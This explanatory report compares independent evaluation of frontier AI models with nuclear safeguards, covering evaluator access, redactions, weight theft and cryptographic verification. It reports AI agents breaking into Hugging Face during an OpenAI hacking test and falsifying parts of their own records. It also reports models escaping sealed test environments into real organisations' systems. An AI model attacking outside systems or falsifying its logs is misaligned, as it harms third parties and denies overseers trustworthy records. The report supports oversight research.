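METR, an American nonprofit, has tested advanced models since 2023. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists these evaluations, most of which were done in partnership with a developer. METR takes no payment for them but accepts free use of the models.

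In 2025 developers mostly gave outside evaluators access to the model itself. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. The testers included METR, Apollo, the American and British governments' AI institutes, and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular). OpenAI also arranged outside tests of GPT-5 for hacking, deception and planning laboratory work.

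The testers often had little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other assessments have lasted more than 20 working days. In a few days, an evaluator can run tests she has already built, but she has little time to design new ones or find out why an old one failed. If she finds nothing dangerous, the model may be harmless, or she may not have had time to find a method that would reveal the danger.

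Outside evaluators gained more access to models in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the final model, its raw chain of thought and a version without safeguards.

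The companies kept more control over publication. Participants in the Frontier Risk Report approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval" of it. A developer could use that power to protect a real secret or to remove an embarrassing finding, and readers couldn't easily tell which it had done.

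### Testing the developers' reasons

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything about its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection".

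One reason developers limit access is that someone could steal a model's weights from an outside evaluator. A developer may spend heavily on guarding its weights, and a small nonprofit that held a copy would be an easier target. Developers therefore have good reason not to hand out copies, but the risk of theft is a weak reason to refuse deeper tests, because evaluators can run many of these tests through a controlled connection without holding the weights. Companies can also give evaluators temporary accounts, record what they do, or have them work on site.

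Some dangerous information can leak even if the model's weights stay secure. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters will learn how to get around them, and could use a version that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, and point out that other industries manage similar risks with confidentiality agreements, staff screening and escorts. They don't measure how often such leaks happen, so a developer could reasonably disagree about the size of the risk.

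Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an evaluator can work some of them out from her results. The probabilities a model produces can reveal its size and parts of its design. Evaluators also work with competing companies, as METR has with OpenAI and Anthropic, and may carry knowledge from one to another without meaning to. Japanese and German firms had a similar fear about nuclear inspectors.

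The strength of this objection depends on what the evaluator is trying to find out. She usually doesn't need the details of a model's architecture to find out whether it deceives its users. But to judge whether training rewarded deception, she needs to see records of what it rewarded. If the developer keeps those records secret even from evaluators, the public has to take its word on that point. A developer that fears only publication can show her the records and restrict what she writes about them, as a state may do with the drawings of a centrifuge hall.

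Privacy is a strong reason to withhold customers' conversations, and few safety questions require them. For example, evaluators need logs of employees' use of a model to find out whether it has tried to evade its developer's controls during internal use. They might want customers' conversations to measure how often customers get past the safeguards. The developer could remove personal details before sharing these conversations, or search them itself and report only the totals, although the evaluators would have to trust those totals.

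Developers can also argue that a hostile state would gain from learning how they train their models or what those models can do in a cyberattack. This risk justifies vetting the evaluators. Government testers may have staff with security clearances, but for an American company the UK AI Security Institute is still part of a foreign government. The risk is a much weaker reason to suppress the evaluators' conclusions, because a rival state learns very little about how to build a model from hearing that the model disobeyed its developer.

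Developers also have less noble reasons for limiting access. Charnock and colleagues mention the staff time that outside evaluations take, possible delays to a release, and damage to a company's reputation if worrying behaviour becomes public. The demands on time are real, but a liaison officer and standard terms could reduce them. Avoiding embarrassment isn't a legitimate reason for secrecy, but a company can easily claim one of the other reasons instead.

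### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented example of these limits is an investigation in the summer of 2026. That July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the access the three were given.

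OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators were not to examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. METR had itself proposed that investigators of such incidents look for root causes. This could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, but OpenAI planned two days.

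The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from a message board the agents had used. When they asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts and the board's full record of 1.2 million entries, but the full record arrived late on the last day. They wrote in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

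OpenAI invited the investigators back for two days in early August. To measure what was missing from their transcripts, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then collected a far more complete set of transcripts and invited the investigators back for two more days.

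The final set of about 1,300 transcripts covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. During this third visit, the investigators learned that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records, which they would have missed if they had left after the two planned days. They found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts.

The check with random messages resembles nuclear accounting, and it worked because OpenAI had given the investigators two records to compare. If a developer hands over only one set of selected transcripts, outsiders can't use this method to tell how much is missing.

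OpenAI restricted the published report more than the investigation. It said the transcripts it supplied were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign otherwise. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed thirty in the public version and had the investigators paraphrase others. A competitor could use such reasoning to train its own models, though thirty passages would be of little help. OpenAI also removed some figures. METR was free to say whether the redactions mattered, and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

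The investigators couldn't question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and its own researchers couldn't use it either. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the team left much of the reading to AI agents, which it considered less reliable than people.

METR also admits that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Redaction rules can't remove this pressure. IAEA inspectors have less reason to feel it, because a state with a safeguards agreement has to let the agency back in.

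### From pledge to contract

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the idea but warned that it "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence.

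Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company computers, office space, and internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI followed on 16 November, on quite different terms. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo, and the research labs Transluce and Goodfire as partners.

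| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Talking to staff | As with a colleague, apart from the exclusions below | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information, details of model architecture | What OpenAI withholds as infeasible, a security risk or intellectual property | Anything beyond an agreed list, unless OpenAI grants a request |
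| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; no results about internal-only models |

The limits on METR's access at Anthropic are the clearest, because they list the secrets in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). Anthropic therefore risks public criticism if it cites security to hide an embarrassing result. But METR is the only evaluator with these terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews for Anthropic and needs the company's approval before publishing.

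Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic pays directly and Anthropic's existing partner in a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. An evaluator that also earns money from a developer in other ways has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, however much access the evaluator gets.

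OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce, one of the evaluators, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI also bans Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was one of those. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above the company's managers will see them, but the public won't. It will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

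Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls an essential part of the agreement. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Readers can then tell that information is missing, even if they don't know what it is.

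In one of the other two projects, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access. In the other, Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but it isn't much of an outside check.

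Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). She also says that staff can point out what outsiders have overlooked. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Those are fair points about a first attempt, but they don't explain why Anthropic could give METR broader terms a month earlier.

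Access to staff is of little use to evaluators if the staff are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

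These arrangements are also too new to judge by results. Transluce was not due to start until December, and a contract doesn't show how often a developer will refuse requests.

### When the test itself does damage

Besides protecting secrets, developers have reason to be cautious because a test of hacking skills can harm outsiders if the model gets out of the test environment. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models reached the open internet from environments that were supposed to be sealed, then entered the real systems of outside organisations. In tests run with Irregular, models from Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems.

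These cases support strict rules on where hacking tests run and what the test machines can connect to. The rules matter most for models without refusals, which are the versions evaluators most want, because they can do more damage if they escape. A developer can reasonably insist on inspecting an evaluator's test environment before supplying such a model, or on hosting the test on its own machines.

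Hosting the test does not guarantee that a developer will contain the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own evaluation, on systems that OpenAI had set up. Poor isolation also gives a developer no reason to withhold training records or old logs, since an evaluator can read those without running a model.

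## What changes when the secret and the dangerous item are the same file?

At an enrichment plant, the dangerous item is the uranium and the main secret is the centrifuge design. An inspector can weigh a cylinder of uranium without taking it away or learning how the centrifuges work. Most compromises in nuclear inspection depend on this separation. Brazil could put panels in front of its centrifuges because inspectors could still weigh the uranium.

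An AI model's weights are both the secret and the dangerous item. They contain the results of the developer's spending on data, chips and research, and someone who stole them could use them to do harm. The American research organisation RAND wrote in its 2024 report on securing weights that a thief would get an AI company's "crown jewels" and a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". A developer therefore can't hide the secret part of the file from inspectors while showing them the dangerous part.

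A nuclear warhead is also dangerous and contains secrets, but an inspector can't carry it away or make another by measuring it.

### Uranium and weights compared

Inspectors can keep accounts of uranium because whatever enters a plant has to leave, stay in store or turn up as waste. They can't account for a model file this way because it can be copied. A developer can give an inspector a digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from the file, to show that a copy is the declared model. But the fingerprint can't show how many other copies exist, and it won't match a copy if someone has altered even one weight.

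Uranium also gives off radiation and leaves dust, which is how inspectors found traces of it at places Iran hadn't declared. Copying a file leaves no such residue, and a terabyte of data fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. The best evidence of copying is in computer logs, which a skilled intruder may be able to edit.

Both items are slow to make the first time. The physicist John Holdren calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that each kilogram of uranium enriched to 93% takes 232 kg of natural uranium and 202 units of separative work. One significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, is about 27 kg of this material, so it takes about 6.2 tonnes of natural uranium and 5,400 units of separative work. About 110 modern Western centrifuges could do that work in a year. A second significant quantity would take the same amount of uranium and work again.

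A large model takes months to train on thousands of chips, but a second copy costs almost nothing. Suppose a model has a trillion weights at one byte each. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and a 10-gigabit link moves it in

(8 × 10¹²) / 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. Even an ordinary 100-megabit office connection would take less than a day.

The owner of stolen uranium has less of it and can notice the loss, but a model can be copied while its owner keeps the whole file. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Sastry and colleagues, who compared control of AI chips with control of uranium and concluded that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

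### Accounts that always balance

The nuclear accounting formula would not detect a theft of model weights, because the thief copies the file and leaves the original in place. A developer therefore has to monitor who opens the file and what data leaves the building.

The IAEA plans for a state that removes a significant quantity all at once and for one that removes it gradually. A thief can also copy weights gradually. At ten gigabytes a day, copying the terabyte would take 100 days, and each day's portion would occupy the 10-gigabit link for eight seconds. Small thefts from a nuclear plant add up in the material balance until measurement error can no longer explain them. Small thefts of weights add up only in the data centre's outgoing traffic, which is already heavy if the company serves millions of customers.

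Giving evaluators a copy of the weights also creates another place from which the complete model can be stolen. Nuclear inspectors take material away too, but too little to matter if stolen. A sample containing 10 grams of uranium enriched to 5% holds half a gram of uranium-235, so a thief would need 150,000 such samples to collect the 75 kg of uranium-235 that counts as a significant quantity at that enrichment.

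The risk grows quickly with the number of copies. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of losing its weights in a given year, and gives copies to four evaluators who each have a 5% chance (these figures are invented). If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy escapes is

1 − 0.98 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 20%.

Few evaluators could afford Security Level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes it as protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers, working with a state's resources.

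A leak of weights is also permanent. Police who recover stolen uranium can weigh it to confirm that they have all of it, but if they recover a stolen drive, they can't tell whether the thief copied the weights first.

### What A. Q. Khan took

Centrifuge and bomb designs are the closest nuclear parallel, because a thief can copy them without taking the originals. A. Q. Khan copied centrifuge designs in the Netherlands in the 1970s.

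Khan started work for Urenco's Dutch subcontractor in May 1972 and within a week was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo without official clearance, according to Laufer's *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005). In late 1974 he had 16 days of unsupervised access to the designs of two advanced German centrifuges, which he was translating into Dutch. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, adds that he could take documents home to translate and asked colleagues to photograph drawings for him. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

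The British file contains no sign that Khan took the job to spy, though Laufer reports that Khan's questions worried Dutch intelligence early on. Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister in September 1974, four months after India tested a nuclear device. A background check in 1972 might therefore have found nothing. Developers who vet outside evaluators face the same difficulty, since a person's loyalties can change after the check.

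Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, less than two and a half years after Khan's return, and by the mid-1980s it had enough for a bomb. According to the US State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009), customers of Khan's network, such as Iran and Libya, could skip the slow early stages of a weapons programme.

Libya's experience suggests that recipients of nuclear designs couldn't skip much of the work. The IAEA reported in 2008 that Libya received centrifuge designs and components in January 1991 but thought they were poor value. A UN embargo then delayed the work. Libya didn't report a successful test of a single centrifuge until 2000, and by April 2002 it hadn't completed one cascade. It also obtained bomb designs, but the IAEA concluded that Libya couldn't have made the parts.

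A thief can copy model weights as easily as a blueprint, but doesn't have to build anything from them. The file is the finished product, and it will run once the thief has the right chips and some competent engineers.

### Copies that kept turning up

The efforts to recover Khan's designs show how hard it is to undo a leak. Libya handed over its bomb documents, and the IAEA keeps them under seal outside the country. But investigators then learned that members of the network had substantial information about making a bomb, some of it on computers. The agency observed that storing such information electronically made it easier to use and spread.

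Switzerland had similar trouble with the Tinners, a family of engineers who worked for the network. The government destroyed their files in 2007, but at the end of 2008 it learned that the federal prosecutor still had copies in its archives, including 58 pages on making nuclear weapons, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*. A bomb design said to be among the destroyed files was reportedly also on computers in Bangkok and several other cities (Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*). A senior IAEA official told the Institute for Science and International Security (2008) that other people had surely received the designs, and asked how anyone could recover the designs without knowing who those people were.

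The Swiss had some options that an AI developer lacks. DW reported that the IAEA apparently told them they could hand the files to one of the five recognised nuclear powers, all of which already had their own bomb designs. Anyone outside the company who receives a developer's weights gains a model they didn't already have.

Switzerland also gave prosecutors a version of the papers with filler text in place of the sensitive passages. This can work for a document because the rest of the text keeps its meaning. But blanking out some of a model's weights produces a different model, and tests on it may reveal little about the original.

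### Why the problem may be smaller than it looks

Most evaluations don't require a copy of the file, because evaluators can connect to the model on the developer's own machines. This answers most of the objection to outside testing.

A model's answers can still leak some of its abilities. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called this "IP theft" and said the government was looking into whether Chinese companies had distilled American models. Experts disagree about how much those companies depend on distillation, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Models Going Rogue Fuels Debate on Cybersecurity*.

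Records of a model's reasoning are especially useful for distillation. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports Xint's claim that a flaw in OpenAI's systems let researchers move such records from one model to another, which could make copying cheaper. An evaluator allowed to read raw reasoning wouldn't need such a flaw. But the developer can log and limit her requests, which it can't do once she has the file.

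These cases concern copying a model through its outputs, not stealing its weights. They show that rivals may want what the models can do, but they are weak evidence of how often anyone steals weights or how much damage a theft would cause.

Another objection is that many capable models are already free to download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes one of them, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 beat two leading American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at rebuilding software projects from scratch, but concedes that it trails the best closed models overall. Evaluators can copy such a model freely, and nobody needs to steal it.

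Stealing a closed model adds danger only to the extent that the model can do more than the best freely available one. By Moonshot's figures, that difference may be little or nothing for some programming work. It could be much larger for planning a cyberattack or making a pathogen, which are the abilities evaluators most need to test. A developer that cites national security to protect a model no more capable than a freely available one has a weak case, though its commercial reasons may still be good.

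In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open models, partly because people defending against cyberattacks need them. Hugging Face had just used such models to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, after the safeguards on closed models blocked some of its work. No government would let a company give away highly enriched uranium just because it was useful for research. Either today's open models are far less dangerous than bomb material, or governments have been slow to respond.

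Even so, theft removes a protection that closed models still have. Anthropic recently found that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned their accounts. It could do both because Claude runs on systems it oversees. A thief with the weights could strip out the safeguards and work unobserved, so the availability of free models is a poor reason to be careless with stronger ones. Similarly, Khan's laboratory began publishing papers on centrifuge design in 1987, with details that Western governments would normally classify, but this didn't make the unpublished designs safe to release.

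A thief could run the one-terabyte model on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each, though it would only just fit in memory. A company or a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent such a server. Running thousands of copies at once, for instance to attack many targets, would take a data centre. The shortage of chips therefore protects against large-scale misuse by small groups, but hardly at all against a government that already has the chips.

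Inspectors can count chips, which are physical objects. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that checks on chips could make AI agreements about as verifiable as past nuclear ones, given substantial preparation. But his argument concerns developing models on thousands of chips. Someone who steals a finished model doesn't need to train it and could run it on eight chips in a rented room, which inspectors looking for large training runs could easily miss.

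Training methods may be worth more than any one set of weights. Developers replace their models every few months, so stolen weights soon fall behind, while a rival that learns the methods can train the next model itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that this know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories rather than held in a single file. A thief can sometimes get what matters from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The paper lists 44 ways the know-how could leak.

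This is a good argument about commercial rivalry, but it offers little reassurance against a thief who wants to misuse the current model next week. It also makes outside evaluation harder, because an evaluator who works in the developer's offices will pick up some of its methods even if the weights never leave its machines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the know-how so that few people see all of it, but an evaluator who needs the training records may need access to several of the divided parts.

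## How could outsiders check an AI model without taking a copy?

Outside evaluators can run most tests without holding a model's weights, as long as a machine that has the weights can run the tests for them. The proposals differ in who controls that machine and how the evaluator can tell it is running the right model.

| Method | What the evaluator learns | What stays hidden | Who must be trusted |
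|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the developer's premises | Almost anything, including what staff say | Whatever the contract excludes | The evaluator, to keep secrets; the developer, to show the real model and full records |
| Remote interface | Results of tests on the model's internals | The weights | The developer, who runs the server |
| Protected hardware | The score on an agreed test | The weights and the test questions | The chip maker |
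| Partial re-running of training | Whether the training records are genuine | Anything outside the chosen parts | Whoever runs the computers used for the check |
| Cryptographic proof | That a particular model gave a particular answer | The weights, in some systems | The people who wrote and checked the software |

### On site or through an interface

METR staff already work on Anthropic's premises. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest showing some of the most sensitive material only on site, to part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. IAEA inspectors read centrifuge drawings in much the same way. Working on site is also the best way for an evaluator to question staff and find records she didn't know to ask for. However, no technical barrier can stop her from remembering what she reads.

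A remote interface reveals less than a copy of the model would. The evaluator designs an experiment, such as recording the model's internal signals while it refuses a request, or training it further on a few hundred examples. The developer's server runs the experiment and returns only the results. Charnock and colleagues note that such interfaces can support some white-box tests without direct access to the weights.

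The developer can also limit how much data an evaluator receives each day. At one gigabyte a day, she would need 1,000 days to smuggle out one terabyte of model weights, even if she received nothing else.

Neither arrangement lets her confirm which model she is testing. A developer could connect her to a safer version, or let her test the real one and then release a different one. Warhead inspectors face the same problem when the host supplies the measuring device.

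### Hardware that reports what it ran

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called an enclave, whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. When the enclave starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software inside and signs it with a secret key that never leaves the hardware. Outsiders can check the signature to confirm which software the enclave is running.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an evaluation system on this principle, which works roughly like this:

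1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the code that will run them.
2. The enclave starts, and both the developer and the auditor check its signed fingerprint.
3. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave runs the test and publishes one overall score, with a signed statement linking it to that model and that test.

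This resembles the information barrier for warheads, except that it protects the inspector's secrets too. An evaluator may not want a developer to see her questions in advance, especially if they concern biological weapons.

The prototype worked, but only with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers had to compress to fit. They ran 500 prompts on each of three standard tests. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (words or word fragments) a second, while the GPU produced 202. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues give a figure of 21.7 times, but that compares an ordinary processor with a GPU and leaves out the cost of the enclave. They expect GPUs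 with the same protections could reduce the overhead to about five times.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes current protected hardware as generally impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. It also warns that the hardware offers limited protection against skilled physical attacks. Such attacks are a concern because the developer may own the building that houses the chips and have sole access to them for years.

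Both sides also have to trust the chip maker. They could repeat the test on several makers' hardware so that each side can rely on the result from a maker it trusts, but then a flaw in any one of the enclaves could expose the weights.

Even a perfect enclave would be better for repeating a standard test than for finding out why a model did something unexpected. Releasing only a single score protects the weights well, but it leaves the evaluator with nothing to follow up. The investigators at OpenAI found falsified records because they could keep asking for more transcripts.

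### Proving which model answered

Cryptographic proofs don't require the two sides to trust a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that binds the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. After the model answers a question, the developer computes a proof that the committed weights produce that answer. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

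Such proofs used to look too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 18 days. The estimate multiplies the number of tokens by 803 seconds, the time an older system, zkLLM, needed to prove one pass through the model. But 18 days looks far too long, because one pass can cover a whole text. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, lists the same 803 seconds as the time for 2,048 tokens.

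Solberg's own system can prove that a 32-billion-weight model produced a given text of 4,096 tokens. The proof takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU, about 50 times as long as producing the text, and costs 6.4 cents. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so Solberg intends the current version for open models.

Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, hides the weights. Anthropic and its partners tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it in 17 seconds. Generating a proof took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

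A developer wouldn't have to prove every reply. Suppose it keeps a fixed log of its replies, and an auditor later picks 300 at random. If the developer had secretly used another model for 1% of them, the auditor's chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Even at 94 times the normal cost, proving one reply in 1,000 would add only about 9% to the developer's computing bill.

Getting a proof to match the model's output exactly is a bigger obstacle than the computing it takes. GPUs normally do rounded arithmetic, and the result can change slightly with the order of the additions. FlashProve and Sable instead prove the output of a version of the model that uses whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies produced in the ordinary way matched the whole-number model's preferred token at every position.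 In Solberg's main test, the whole-number version's preferred token differed from the original's about 14% of the time. A developer would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to its customers or accept a looser check.

Faster methods have other drawbacks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes spot-checking a few paths through the network, which takes milliseconds instead of the 388 seconds zkLLM needed for a 7-billion-weight model. However, the method relies on weaker assumptions, and each proof includes some of the actual weights, which a developer with a closed model is unlikely to accept.

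These proofs can show that customers are using the model that evaluators tested, but not that the evaluators tested it well. FlashProve is a research prototype, and Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

### Checking how a model was trained

An evaluator needs records she can trust to find out whether training rewarded deception. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are working on, while the developer keeps a full record of the training. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to account for the fingerprints. They would then re-run parts of the training, on computers both sides trusted, to check whether the recorded steps produced each saved version of the weights from the one before.

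Suppose the training record has 1,000 segments and inspectors re-run 60 of them, using about 6% of the original computation. If the developer forged 50 segments, the inspectors have about a 96% chance of picking at least one. If it forged only one, the chance is 6%. Partial re-running is therefore likely to expose an invented training history but will probably miss a brief alteration.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) describes a newer design that avoids handing over the segments. Before training, the developer publishes fingerprints of the data, the starting weights and the model's architecture. During training, devices owned by the auditor record fingerprints of the traffic between the computers. The auditor then picks steps to check, and the developer re-runs them privately and supplies a proof that they match. Without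 the traffic records, a developer could invent a consistent set of fingerprints for a training run that never happened.

Nobody has built this system. Its designers estimate that it would add roughly 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, mostly because the chips must repeat their calculations exactly, and that a working prototype would take about 36 months. They list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, a serious gap because developers use that stage to reward or punish a model's behaviour.

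Existing proofs of training are much more limited. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), proving a single step of light fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times longer than the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) needs only 41 to 59 seconds of proving, but it certifies the outcome of training, not the steps that led to it, so an evaluator couldn't use it to learn what the developer had rewarded.

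Governments checking an international agreement would also need to know that a rival had no hidden training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this as a separate task from confirming that an evaluation is authentic. Sensors that measure a data centre's power use could help. Because they show only roughly what the chips are doing, they are easier for a host to accept but also easier to misread. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) favours several independent layers of checks, so that one broken device wouldn't make the whole system fail.

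### Managed access for AI

Article 7 of the Additional Protocol lets a state restrict inspectors on three grounds, and each has a counterpart in AI.

**Proliferation-sensitive information** covers a model's weights and any methods that would help someone build a dangerous model. The need to protect it justifies refusing to hand over a copy of the model and keeping some results out of public reports, such as a working technique for getting around the model's safeguards. It doesn't justify stopping a vetted evaluator from looking for such a technique, because evaluators are often trying to find out whether one exists.

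For AI models, the equivalent of **safety and physical protection** is computer security. Precautions such as temporary accounts and isolated test machines are easy to combine with a thorough evaluation, so this ground for limiting access fits AI best.

Commercially sensitive information is the hardest to handle. A company can often hide its model's architecture, just as Brazil could hide its bearings, but it can't hide its reward records from an evaluator checking whether training encouraged deception. Even an evaluator who can only read those records on site will learn something a competitor would value.

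Under Article 7, the IAEA must still be able to do whatever is needed for credible assurance, however much the host covers up. Most AI contracts lack an equivalent rule. METR's terms at Anthropic list what the company may withhold, and METR can complain publicly about a redaction, but no rule requires Anthropic to lift an exclusion that prevents METR from answering its question.

### Credible assurance of what?

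Such a rule would need a definition of credible assurance for an AI model, which nobody has agreed on. This is the weakest point in the comparison with the IAEA. The IAEA has figures for how much missing plutonium matters and how quickly it must detect the loss, but AI evaluators have no agreed figures for how much dangerous ability is too much or how likely their tests should be to find it.

Brundage and colleagues describe four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice and recommend the second level for the leading developers in the near term. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

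The levels describe how much an auditor has to trust the company, but they don't cover what she must find out about the model. An auditor could rule out deception by the company and still not know whether its model can help someone make a pathogen, because the company may not know either.

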